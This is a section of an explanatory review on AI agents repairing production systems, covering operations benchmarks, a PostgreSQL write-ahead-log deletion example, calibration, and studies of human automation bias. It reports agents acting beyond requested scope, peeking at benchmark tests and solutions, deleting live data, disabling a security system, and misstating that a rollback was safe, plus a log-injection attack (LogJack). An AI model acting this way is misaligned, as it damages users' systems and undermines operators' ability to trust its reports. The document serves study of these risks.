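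The agent product seemed to matter more than the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted out of scope in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, an open-source agent that asks before it continues. However, a result published soon afterward by an overlapping team suggests that asking for permission does not solve most of the problem.

In *SNARE*, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 10,000 harmless requests through the same four products with five models and found overeager behaviour in 19.51% of runs. The product again explained more of the variation than the model did (56% against 21%). This time, however, OpenHands had the highest average rate of the four, 36%, and its rate with Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 42.8%.

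Differences in method could explain much of the reversal. SNARE counts a run as overeager if the agent adds or removes any file the user did not ask about, even if the user would have been happy with the change, so a product that leaves extra files behind scores badly. It also favours scenarios that most often make a given agent overeager, and adds small nudges to the prompts. The SNARE paper states that its figures measure how often the method can elicit the behaviour, not how often it occurs in normal use. Overeager-Gen also has measurement error, since human reviewers agreed with only about three-quarters of the violations it flagged in a sample.

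Both studies support the view that the program around a model affects how far the model exceeds its instructions, but they don't support a ranking of the products. The large share of variation due to the product is compatible with the ROGUE-AI finding that the environment and task matter most, because the main ROGUE-AI runs used a single agent program and could not measure differences between products.

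## Operations benchmarks: how often the proposed repair is wrong, and why it sounds certain

Most of the experiments described so far gave an agent a routine task. In operations benchmarks, researchers deliberately break a system, ask an agent to find and repair the fault, and score the result. This is about as close to a real outage as a repeatable test can get. The benchmarks give fairly good evidence of how often repairs fail, but much weaker evidence of how often they make things worse.

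### Breaking a system on purpose

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) contains 90 problems of this kind. Each one runs an open-source application on Kubernetes under simulated customer traffic, and a program called an injector then introduces a fault. In one problem, the injector changes a network port setting so that part of a social network stops working and users' requests fail. Nobody tells the agent what the fault is. The agent can read logs and measurements and run Kubernetes commands that change the system.

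The agent first submits a written diagnosis. A language model compares it with the known cause by answering nine yes-or-no questions about whether the agent found the right component, described the fault in enough detail (such as the wrong port number) and judged the extent of the problem correctly. The diagnosis must score at least seven-ninths to pass. On a sample of 100 diagnoses, the model and a human expert agreed 95 times.

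The agent then repairs the system and reports that it has finished. This time code scores the result by checking that the fault is gone and the application is healthy again. Scoring the two steps separately is useful because an agent can name the cause but fail to fix the fault, or fix it without knowing the cause.

Clark and colleagues ran every problem three times with each agent, both in a quiet system and in one with "noise", meaning brief, unrelated disturbances that clear up by themselves. Each cell below gives the quiet result first and the noisy result second.

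| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both in the same run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6%, 62.6% | 75.6%, 76.3% | 60.7%, 53.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0%, 59.3% | 63.7%, 61.9% | 53.3%, 45.9% |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5%, 51.5% | 78.5%, 61.1% | 54.8%, 39.6% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4%, 38.1% | 40.4%, 41.9% | 27.4%, 26.7% |

Repairs therefore failed in about one-fifth to three-fifths of runs. Newer models would probably score better, but their repairs may still work more often after a correct diagnosis. In these tests, repairs worked 68% to 89% of the time after a correct diagnosis and 22% to 62% of the time after a wrong one. When a repair worked despite a wrong diagnosis, the agent had either matched a familiar symptom to its usual remedy or kept trying until something helped. In the quiet system, Stratus with Claude Sonnet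 4.6 averaged 3.82 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.88 after a correct one.

Retrying improves an agent's score, but in production each extra attempt is another change to a live system, based on a theory that may be wrong. Stratus, an agent built for operations, can undo a failed attempt before making the next one. An operator who pastes one suggestion after another into a terminal usually has no such mechanism.

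SREGym's results don't distinguish new damage from failure to repair. An agent that breaks a second component will probably fail the health check, and so get the same score as an agent that did nothing.

### Sixty faults in an hour

*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) puts an agent in charge of a live application while about 60 faults arrive over an hour, with an average of about six active at once. The agent runs every two minutes, reads the alerts and may act. Each fault disappears by itself after four to twelve minutes, and a repair counts only if it takes effect before then.

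Nine methods used a language model, and each was tested with Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, chosen partly for their low cost. The best combination, Keep-agent with Kimi K2.5, scored 41.3 out of 100. A tenth method used only a fixed table of rules, such as rolling back a service whose error rate is high. It scored 33.5, higher than the other 17 combinations. Most of the points came from grouping alerts correctly and finding causes, and no method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults.

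The pace explains part of that low figure. In shorter runs, where faults stayed in place until the end, an agent called ReAct repaired half of the faults when there were five and 18% when there were ten. In the full runs it repaired 0.6%. Other conditions also differed between the shorter and full runs, so Tian and colleagues don't claim to have isolated the effect of load. Few on-call engineers face 60 faults in an hour, so 2.4% is not a forecast for an ordinary outage.

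For judging an assistant's advice, it is more useful to look at which services the agents changed. With Kimi K2.5, 46% of Keep-agent's 69 actions and 47% of RAG's 68 actions changed a service where no active fault originated. Some of these actions may have come too late, and others may have changed a service that was only affected by a fault elsewhere. In either case, the service did not need repair at that moment.

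The other methods that acted usually chose the right service but the wrong remedy. Of ReAct's 46 actions, 44 targeted faults that were never repaired. In one run, Claude Code correctly identified a service with a bad software version, which called for a rollback. But it first tried two configuration changes that did nothing and a patch that the benchmark's safety rules rejected. It then rolled the service back with two minutes left, which was too late for the repair to take effect.

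### Measuring new damage

One of SRE-Marathon's two measures of harm compares users' failed and slow requests with those in a run of the same faults where nobody acts. A result above 100% means users would have been better off without the agent. With Kimi K2.5, three methods did clearly worse than inaction: RAG (150.5%), COCA (132.3%) and Codex (131.7%). With GPT-5.6 Luna, all three were below 100%.

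This measure seems noisy. ORBIT, another of the methods, took no action with Kimi K2.5, yet its result was 92.8%. OpsMem reached 124.3% with only five actions in three runs, which is more likely to reflect chance variation than five extremely harmful actions. RAG's result is harder to attribute to chance, although Tian and colleagues recorded inaction only once per release for comparison.

The second measure is the share of an agent's actions that fall outside the part of the system affected by the incident or break a safety rule. For ReAct, this was 22% with Kimi K2.5 and 35% with GPT-5.6 Luna, and all of these actions were outside the affected part. But the agents acted through 19 prepared tools, for tasks such as restarting, rolling back and changing a setting. They had no general command line and no tool for deleting data, so SRE-Marathon measures disruption much better than it measures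 destruction.

*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives agents full administrator rights and a real command line. Its 12 tasks range from restoring a server's power remotely to recovering a damaged database. It tests 18 combinations of agent program and model, with three attempts at each task. The strongest, Claude Code with Fable 5, scored 89.2% on average but completed only 28 of its 36 attempts perfectly. The weakest averaged 45.5%.

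Across all the agents, 91.5% of checks on immediate function passed, compared with 80.9% of checks on whether the repair survived a restart. A repair that is lost at the next restart can easily cause a second outage, perhaps when the people who understood the first one are off duty. Only 38.9% of cleanup checks passed, though these all came from two tasks.

Some of InfraBench's checks detect new damage, such as lost data or another server becoming unreachable. In one task, based on a real incident at a university computing centre, some agents repaired a mismatch between security keys but cut off a neighbouring server in the process. However, the overall score does not separate such damage from incomplete repair.

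Gao and colleagues also had a language model search the logs for risky commands, and reported 27 out of 16,511 (0.16%). In 22 of these, the agent was inspecting or using the benchmark's own tests and solutions, which is a kind of cheating. Of the other five, three were destructive file operations and two switched off a security system. Agents deleted live data from Cassandra, a database that keeps copies on several servers, and wiped one server to make it rejoin the others after a network fault. GitLab's engineers emptied a server for a similar reason in 2017, before the accidental deletion on the primary server.

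The low rate of flagged commands is not very reassuring. Almost no logs survived for some of the agents, and Gao and colleagues caution that a command without a flag may not have been reviewed. Counting by command also makes the risk look smaller than counting by attempt, since one bad command among hundreds is enough to cause damage. Of the 515 attempts with logs, 16 (about 3%) contain at least one flagged command.

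Databases have their own benchmarks. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *DIAGDBENCH*, describe an earlier one, DBA-Bench, as 241 cases for PostgreSQL and another database, TiDB. Their own has 454 test cases for PostgreSQL and MySQL. Each case runs a set of queries on a healthy database, injects a fault that slows or breaks them, and asks the agent for a repair script and a written report. The benchmark applies the script and runs the queries again. If they took *t*₀ seconds on the healthy database and take *t*₁ after the repair, the ratio

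*r = t₁ / t₀*

shows how much of the slowdown remains. A language model grades the report on the cause, the evidence, the suggested repair and operational safety.

The best agent, ReAct with GPT-6 Astra, scored 56.24, and most agents scored below 45. These are current models, but Zhao and colleagues chose difficult cases. They ran an agent using the older model o3 on 7,394 candidates, kept the 600 on which it left the most damage unrepaired, and had a database administrator review them. The scores therefore don't show how often an agent fails on a typical database fault. The benchmark can detect some new damage caused by a repair, because deleting rows may change the query results, but it would probably miss deletions from tables that the queries never read.

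| Benchmark | What it tests | Best result | Does it measure new damage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SREGym | 90 problems on Kubernetes | 78.5% of runs repaired | Not separately from failure to repair |
| SRE-Marathon | About 60 overlapping faults per run | 41.3 out of 100 | Yes, as harm to users and actions in the wrong place |
| InfraBench | 12 infrastructure tasks | 89.2% average score | Partly, through checks on surviving data and servers |
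| DiagDBench | 454 difficult database faults | 56.24 | Partly, through changed query results and a judged report |

### Wrong diagnoses that fit the evidence

Agents often settle on a wrong cause because it is the first one that looks plausible. All the agents in SREGym did this, and sometimes the cause they picked was only noise. In several cases, an agent later found evidence of the real fault but ignored it because it was unrelated to the noise the agent was pursuing. When the injected fault was a failing disk, the agents blamed the application's error handling, and none suggested examining the disk.

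*Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (Pinto, 2026) covers eight database incidents over ten days in a company's system for sending marketing messages. Pinto worked at the company and directed Claude Code through all eight. Five involved concurrency, meaning the problem arose only when many operations ran at once. In all five, the agent's first explanation or fix was wrong. Of the first fixes for the other three, two held and one treated only the symptom.

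One of the five was a deadlock, in which two transactions each hold a lock that the other needs. PostgreSQL's log recorded which transactions were involved, but the agent could read only the application's log, which cut the message off partway. That log showed that one process was waiting for a row, but not which process was blocking it. Since the agent couldn't remove the cause, it wrote code to retry after a deadlock and claimed in a comment that the rollback between attempts was safe. The rollback also discarded other work that the system had not yet saved, so the repair introduced a new fault. The final fix used a savepoint, which lets the database undo only the failed part.

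In another case, messages were going out too slowly. The agent proposed six causes over several days, and measurements ruled out each one. The real cause was a limit in a settings file. The agent could have read the file at any time, but only live measurements could show that the system was reaching the limit. In a third incident, the agent began investigating in a test environment instead of production, then called an old problem from September "the smoking gun".

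The agent's guesses were hard to check. It could write a database query, but a person had to run it, and a brief lock might have cleared by then. To see locks as they happened, the agent had to add monitoring code and release it to production. Other guesses were released as fixes, and the team learned they were wrong when the failure continued.

Pinto concludes that lack of access to evidence limits the agent more than its reasoning does. The support for this is thin. All five concurrency incidents involved missing access, but four also involved a reasoning error, where the agent could have found the information that refuted its guess. In hindsight, one can nearly always name a measurement that would have helped. The same person also directed the agent and classified its mistakes. About 79% of the calls went to DeepSeek models, so a stronger model might have avoided some of the errors.

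In the eight incidents, none of the wrong guesses contradicted what the agent had already seen, so an operator who checked a diagnosis only against the evidence quoted in support of it would have found nothing wrong. It would have been better to ask what else could produce the same evidence, and which measurement would tell the explanations apart. The evidence may also be false. Shah found in *LogJack* (2026) that an attacker can mislead an assistant by writing text into a log.

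### A full disk and the wrong log files

A repair can fit everything the operator can see and still destroy data. Suppose an online shop's PostgreSQL database stops at 2 a.m. with the error "No space left on device". The operator finds that a directory called `pg_wal` takes up 180 GB of the 200 GB disk. It contains about 11,500 files of 16 MB each, some of them three weeks old. The operator pastes this into an assistant, which replies that these are old log files and suggests deleting everything more than a day old.

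This advice is wrong here because `pg_wal` holds PostgreSQL's write-ahead log, which is part of the database. When a customer places an order, PostgreSQL writes the change to this log first and to the table's own files later. Periodic checkpoints bring the table files up to date, and until the next one completes, the latest orders may exist on disk only in the log. After a crash, PostgreSQL recovers them by replaying the log from the last completed checkpoint. The same advice would be good for most programs. Deleting last month's web server log, for example, loses only a record of past requests.

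PostgreSQL normally removes or reuses these files once it no longer needs them. If 180 GB has piled up, something is probably preventing that, and the effect of deleting the files depends on the cause.

| Why the files piled up | What deleting them can break | What to repair instead |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints are failing | The database may not start, because it still needs old files for crash recovery | Whatever stops the checkpoints |
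| A second server has stopped copying the log, and PostgreSQL is keeping the files for it | The second server can't catch up, and someone must rebuild it | Reconnect that server, or remove its claim on the files if it has been retired |
| The job that copies the log to backup storage is failing | The backups have a gap, and restoring an older one cannot go past it | The copying job |

The first row is the worst. If the database won't start, the operator may find `pg_resetwal`, a PostgreSQL tool that can force the database to start by discarding its log. The shop may then come back online with missing orders and inconsistent tables. In the third row, everything appears to work after the deletion until someone needs the backup and discovers that the recovery point is three weeks old.

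A safer repair starts by making space without touching `pg_wal`, for instance by enlarging the disk or moving unrelated files elsewhere. The database can usually start after that, and the operator can query `pg_replication_slots`, which lists the servers for which PostgreSQL is keeping files, and `pg_stat_archiver`, which counts failed copies to backup storage. Once the operator fixes the cause, PostgreSQL removes the surplus files itself. This takes longer than running one delete command, but the operator doesn't have to guess which files matter.

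People were deleting PostgreSQL's write-ahead log files long before coding assistants existed. The directory was called `pg_xlog` until version 10, when PostgreSQL's developers renamed it because some users had taken the files for dispensable logs and lost data by deleting them. In an informal test of ChatGPT in its early days, 23 of 40 answers to questions about PostgreSQL were misleading or wrong, and one recommended deleting write-ahead log files to recover disk space. The test is old and a poor guide to current models.

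An InfraBench task measured a related mistake more recently. The agent has to recover a SQLite database using its write-ahead log. Opening the database can trigger a checkpoint that discards the part of the log needed for the recovery, so the agent should copy the database and log files before running any tool on them. In 13 of the 18 combinations of agent and model, at least one attempt opened the database first.

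Five combinations, including Claude Code with Fable 5, solved the task in all three attempts, so the better current models can evidently avoid the mistake. These scores may be somewhat inflated, because 19 of the 22 commands that probed the benchmark's tests occurred on this task. The mistake is hard to catch by looking for dangerous commands, because opening a database looks like a harmless read. The command audit listed only three destructive file operations in the whole study.

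### Calibration

The assistant in the disk example could have given the same advice and added that it was only 60% sure what the files were. Whether such a number helps depends on calibration, which is how closely a source's confidence matches how often it is right.

Suppose an assistant gives 100 diagnoses, each with a stated confidence of 90%. If 90 are right, it is well calibrated. If only 60 are right, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points, and an operator who expected 10 wrong diagnoses gets 40.

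A second assistant is also right 60 times out of 100 but reports 60% confidence each time. It is perfectly calibrated but no more accurate than the first. The operator knows to be careful but can't tell which diagnoses to check. A third assistant reports 95% confidence in 50 diagnoses and 25% in the other 50, and is right about that often in each group. Its accuracy is still 60%, the average of the two, but the operator can now focus on checking the doubtful half. Good calibration is most valuable when confidence varies between diagnoses.

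Assistants often state flatly that the root cause is, say, an expired certificate, without giving a probability, and most readers will take such a statement as near-certain. On SREGym, Claude Code diagnosed 62.6% of the noisy problems correctly, so if it had stated every diagnosis flatly, more than a third of those statements would have been wrong.

This comparison is only illustrative, because none of the four benchmarks scores the agent's confidence. They therefore can't show whether agents are less confident when they are more likely to be wrong. Evidence from other fields is discouraging; in the authorship test described earlier, the least accurate of the six models was also the most confident.

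The program around a model can also require an answer. In SRE-Marathon, Keep-agent and RAG require the model to give a root cause for every incident, while a repair is optional. ORBIT publishes at least a tentative cause for each open incident. These requirements give the model little opportunity to report that the evidence is insufficient. Some agents also wrote far more reports as faults accumulated, without gathering much more evidence. ReAct's reports per two-minute turn rose from 3.9 to 35.5, while its reads of the system rose only from 8.9 to 13.8.

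### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces confident errors to how developers train and grade models. In the first stage of training, a model learns to produce text that resembles its examples. It can learn spelling this way because the same patterns recur constantly, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. If the date appears once in the training text, or never, the model can't reliably distinguish it from other plausible dates, so it will produce some wrong dates even if every training document was correct.

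Much of what matters in an outage is specific to the site and missing from training text. A model can learn what `pg_wal` is from the manual, but not whether a particular site has a second server that stopped copying data three weeks ago. It has to check the system, request the information, or state that the information is missing. Otherwise, it will assume whatever is most common elsewhere.

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the usual way of grading discourages it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average by guessing and zero by admitting ignorance, so guessing is better even when *p* is 5%. A developer who selects models by these scores will tend to select the ones that guess.

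The operations benchmarks also give a wrong diagnosis the same score as a missing one. In SRE-Marathon, an agent can earn up to one point per fault, a third each for grouping the alerts, finding the cause and repairing it, and it earns nothing for the second stage whether it names the wrong cause or none. SREGym treats the two alike as well. This is tolerable in a test but worrying in training, and Clark and colleagues want to turn SREGym into a training environment for agents. Tian and colleagues suggest a similar use for their measures. Training on these scores alone could make agents better at repairs but also teach them to name a cause every time.

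Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for wrong answers and telling the model the penalty in advance. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *c* points and "I don't know" earns 0. The average score from answering is

*p − (1 − p)c*

and this is positive only if *p* is greater than *c / (1 + c)*. With a penalty of 9 points, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. At 60%, answering would lose 3 points on average.

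The same formula gives a rough rule for commands if *c* is the harm done by a wrong command divided by the benefit of a right one. Suppose the right repair would end an outage an hour sooner. If a mistaken restart wastes ten minutes, *c* is one-sixth, and the restart is worth trying above about 14% confidence. If a mistaken deletion takes 99 hours of recovery work, *c* is 99, and the deletion is worth trying only above 99% confidence. If the data cannot be recovered, the threshold is higher still.

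An assistant can be right to guess during an outage, as long as the guess is easy to reverse. A benchmark that scores every mistake as zero gives a mistaken restart the same score as a mistaken deletion. To train appropriate caution, it would have to measure the damage a mistake causes and lower the score accordingly.

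## Studies of people: relying on advice under pressure

A wrong repair does no harm if the operator recognises it and doesn't run it. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied how often people catch such errors, at first mostly with aircraft systems and later with medical ones. They call the main danger automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it against other evidence. None of the experiments below took place during a real outage, so applying their results to operators is an inference.

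### Following bad advice and missing what the aid leaves out

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. People make a commission error when they follow wrong advice, as when an operator runs a bad deletion command that an assistant suggested. They make an omission error when they miss a problem because the aid did not point it out, as when an operator never looks at the broken backups because the assistant didn't mention them.

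*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the classic experiment, and *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, gives the details. Eighty students flew a simplified flight simulator, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. They also had to press the right button at each of 100 events. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

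The aid gave no message at six events. Students with the aid missed 41% of these events, and students without it missed 3%. On six other occasions, the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges or map, and the students followed it 65% of the time. Only one student resisted all six wrong recommendations, while 23% followed every one. The 65% has no baseline because students without the aid received no recommendations.

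These students estimated that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Evidently, knowing that a source can be wrong doesn't make people check it. The Meta employee also knew that the advice came from a bot. The students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds.

The aid was still useful overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. It prevented many ordinary mistakes and introduced a smaller number of new ones. That is an improvement only if the new mistakes aren't much more harmful.

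In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka tested four remedies. Adding a second crew member made no detectable difference, nor did telling people they must verify the aid's advice or displaying "Verify" beside it. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not reduce omission errors. The second crew member was also busy with arithmetic problems, as colleagues usually are with other work during an outage, so the experiment did not test a dedicated reviewer.

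Professional pilots made a similar mistake in a situation much closer to a destructive repair. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire. Nearly all of them still shut down an engine, then stated on a questionnaire that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

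Mosier, Skitka and Heers also tested pilots of highly automated aircraft. Making the pilots formally accountable had no significant effect, but those who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Some pilots also remembered seeing confirming signs that had not been there. An operator who writes in a postmortem that the dashboards supported the assistant's diagnosis could be making the same honest mistake.

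### Wrong answers from language models

Unlike a cockpit warning, a language model can argue for its answer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied whether people learn to discount a bad adviser. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant for up to five minutes each. The researchers had instructed the assistant to argue for either the right answer or the wrong one. The first four conversations established its track record, and the researchers used the fifth to measure its influence.

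When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, a consistently helpful assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%. So participants learned whether to trust the assistant only when they saw the correct answers. The researchers chose questions that most people find hard, and the participants in the first experiment were undergraduates. Engineers working on a familiar system should do better, though perhaps not when the fault is in a part they have never worked on.

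Operators do get some feedback during an outage, because they can see whether the error rate falls. This should help them stop trusting an assistant whose suggested restarts keep failing. It helps much less with destructive commands, because operators may not learn that a command was wrong until it has deleted the database.

Doctors also follow wrong answers in their own field. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* was a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025 with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% did. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

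That group's diagnostic score was 14 percentage points lower after adjustment. This average includes the three cases without errors, so if those were unaffected, scores on the other three were about 28 points lower. The course did not solve the problem, but because everyone had taken it, the trial cannot show whether it helped.

The study closest to operations work comes from computer security. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025), who works at Microsoft, tested the company's phishing triage agent on 167 professional analysts, who decided which emails in a queue of 25 were malicious. One group saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, and a control group did not. Bono planted one false alarm and one false all-clear in each queue.

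| Agent's verdict | Analysts who saw it and agreed | Analysts who reached the same verdict without it |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correctly | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, correctly | 86% | 65% |
| Malicious, wrongly | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, wrongly | 46% | 17% |

A false all-clear made analysts much more likely to miss a real threat, while a false alarm made no significant difference. They apparently investigated when the agent raised an alarm and relaxed when it gave an all-clear. This is worrying for operations because advice to delete something usually depends on an all-clear, such as "these are old log files" or "these resources are duplicates".

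Agreeing with the agent was still sensible on average. In a queue with 19 correct all-clears and one false one, analysts who saw the agent's verdicts got about four more harmless emails right than those who didn't, and missed about 0.3 more threats. At those rates, deferring is worthwhile unless a missed threat is more than about 14 times as harmful as a false alarm. Wrongly approving a deletion in production is often far more than 14 times as harmful as wrongly blocking one, so a habit that works well for sorting email could be disastrous there.

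### Stated confidence and explanations

Bono had told the analysts that the agent was right about 80% of the time when it called an email malicious and 95% of the time when it called one harmless. These figures almost exactly matched the agent's accuracy on the queue, yet nearly half of the analysts missed the planted threat. Even accurate averages don't show an analyst which particular verdict needs checking.

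A warning about the particular case seems to work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gave 72 physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which were wrong. One group also saw the model's general accuracy and, beside each recommendation, a numerical rating with a red, amber or green light. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9). The rating was the average of three models from different families, so it was closer to a second opinion than to an assistant's statement of its own confidence. Because the trial tested both cues together, it can't separate their effects.

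On-call engineers disagree about whether confidence labels help. In *ARGUS*, Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner (2026) built an assistant that diagnoses Kubernetes faults and showed its reports on ten test faults to six engineers at one company. Each report had a confidence label. Two engineers found it useful, but three either ignored it or considered it harmful, and one of those three worried that a high-confidence label shown early could send the whole team in the wrong direction.

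The published results support the worry. ARGUS bases its label on how many of its data requests succeeded and how many kinds of background document it found, not on whether the answer is right. Under that rule, both reports whose fixes failed the study's usefulness test qualify for "Very High". One of them recommended looking in Amazon's image registry for an image that came from Docker Hub.

All six engineers relied on the diagnosis but questioned the recommended fixes. Questioning the fixes is sensible but not enough, because a wrong diagnosis can make a bad command look reasonable, as in the full-disk example.

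*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research which found that explanations can make people rely more on wrong advice, and that they reduce over-reliance only when checking the answer is easy compared with working it out alone. An operator can only believe or doubt the explanation "PostgreSQL no longer needs these files" unless the assistant also provides a query to run that lists the servers still needing them. The same summary reports that over-reliance falls when people decide for themselves before seeing the advice. An operator can do this quickly by writing down a suspected cause before opening the assistant.

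### Does expertise protect people?

Experience helps people resist wrong advice, but not enough to rely on. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

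| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right. The researchers had made up the suggestions and deliberately built trust first, so these figures don't estimate error rates in a hospital. But an operator whose assistant has just given ten good answers is in a similar position to the participants.

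Other evidence suggests that experiments exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four others. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the tasks or knowledge of them. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks resembling their real jobs. Unlike those online workers, people responsible for production have a stake in the result.

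A trial in real clinics suggests the same. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by physicians who had a chatbot's help with notes by those who did not, and found that the two sets could not be reliably distinguished. The physicians evidently weren't copying the chatbot's text wholesale, but the notes don't show how they would have responded if the chatbot had made a serious error.

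An assistant is likely to be both most useful and most dangerous when experts are working outside their own area, because they may then be least able to check its advice. The engineers who reviewed ARGUS's reports estimated that it would save 20 to 30 minutes on faults in an unfamiliar messaging system, but only two to five on routine faults. Anyone on call for a large system regularly has to work outside their own area.

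### Time pressure and fatigue

People responding to outages are often rushed and short of sleep, but there is little evidence on how either affects their use of an assistant. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) cites earlier work finding that time pressure generally makes people reason less well and rely more on mental shortcuts. One might therefore expect it to increase automation bias.

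*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested the effect of time pressure directly, with medical experts estimating the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 560 assessments, the experts gave an estimate, saw an AI's advice and could then revise. They moved from the right side of a clinical threshold to the wrong side in 38 cases (about 7%), and from the wrong side to the right side in 29. The 7% rate was about the same with and without time pressure, but the experts' errors were larger under pressure. There were too few cases to test this pattern statistically, so the study only describes it.

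If operators responded to time pressure as the pathologists did, urgency would not make them accept bad advice more often, but the bad advice they accepted would do more damage. The comparison is tenuous because the pathologists were examining microscope slides, and their time limit lacked much of what makes an outage stressful, such as lost revenue and colleagues asking for updates.

Fatigue is an even larger gap, since none of the experiments described here compared rested people with tired ones. Researchers in neighbouring fields acknowledge that the evidence is missing. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), security staff ranked over-reliance as a greater concern than hallucination, and the paper proposes future work comparing senior and junior analysts under time pressure. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026)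 assumes that a well-written but wrong account misleads the operator, and notes that research on automation bias makes this plausible but does not establish it.

### Repair shops and an anonymous engineer

Computer repair shops provide some weaker evidence. In *AI probably does lead to more computer security disasters*, written for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) asked shops in Germany whether customers had followed wrong instructions from a chatbot. Shops in Bonn and Schweinfurt had not seen a case. Alexey Lavrov in Munich had seen several cases in which a chatbot encouraged someone with a damaged hard drive to keep running tests and rebooting, which can make the damage worse.

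These are real cases of advice making a fault worse, which are rare in the published record. But three shops are too few to establish a rate, and the customers were ordinary computer users rather than operators. Kayser-Bril acknowledges that people who trust a chatbot blindly might have done something foolish anyway. He argues that a chatbot's persuasiveness makes people more confident in bad fixes than a web search would, but he calls this argument largely theoretical.

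*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an anonymous Amazon engineer who said that people rely on AI so much that "they stop reviewing the code altogether". This is one person's impression, and it concerns writing software rather than repairing it. Nolan also quotes an executive at CodeRabbit, a code-review company, about AI-written code that would have taken down the company's production database. The company evidently caught the code in time, but the executive has a commercial interest in telling the story.

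### What ignoring good advice costs

Operators can also trust an assistant too little. If the assistant correctly identifies a bad release and the operator spends another hour looking elsewhere, customers lose another hour of service. This delay would not appear in any published case as harm caused by an assistant.

In some settings, people reject correct advice more often than they accept wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found this among both 1,592 members of the public and cadets at West Point, the US military academy. The public switched to a wrong recommendation in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. These rates are far lower than those in the flight simulator, partly because they count only people who changed an answer they had already given.

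Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* that access to a language model did not significantly improve the diagnoses of 50 physicians. Yet the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who used conventional resources. Much of the model's potential benefit did not carry over to the physicians' decisions.

Field studies of people handling live incidents suggest that assistants shorten them, although most of the evidence comes from companies that sell assistants. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) compared 89 organisations that adopted Microsoft's Security Copilot with 88 similar ones that did not, across 95,522 security incidents. The first two months showed no significant change, but by the third month adopters resolved incidents about 30% faster relative to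 the others. Adopters may also have been improving in other ways at the same time.

In *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, D'Antonio and Xie (2025) gave eight on-call engineers at Amazon Web Services an agent that commented on each new ticket, typically within 36 seconds. The study covered 232 incidents over 17 weeks, and the engineers praised the agent's speed. But there was no control group, and resolution times varied too much to show an effect. For automatic alarms, the weekly average in the second phase ranged from under one day to almost nine. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) cites user experiments in which on-call engineers using the tool Nissist cut mitigation time by 95% to 99% compared with manual work. Those figures are second-hand and seem too high to expect in ordinary use.

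Bono's phishing trial is the best evidence of a gain in speed without a clear loss of safety. Analysts who reviewed only the emails flagged by an agent that was right 80% of the time found about five times as many real threats per minute. They caught 70% of all threats, compared with 79% for the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But most of the gain came from not reading harmless emails, and nobody in the trial could delete anything.

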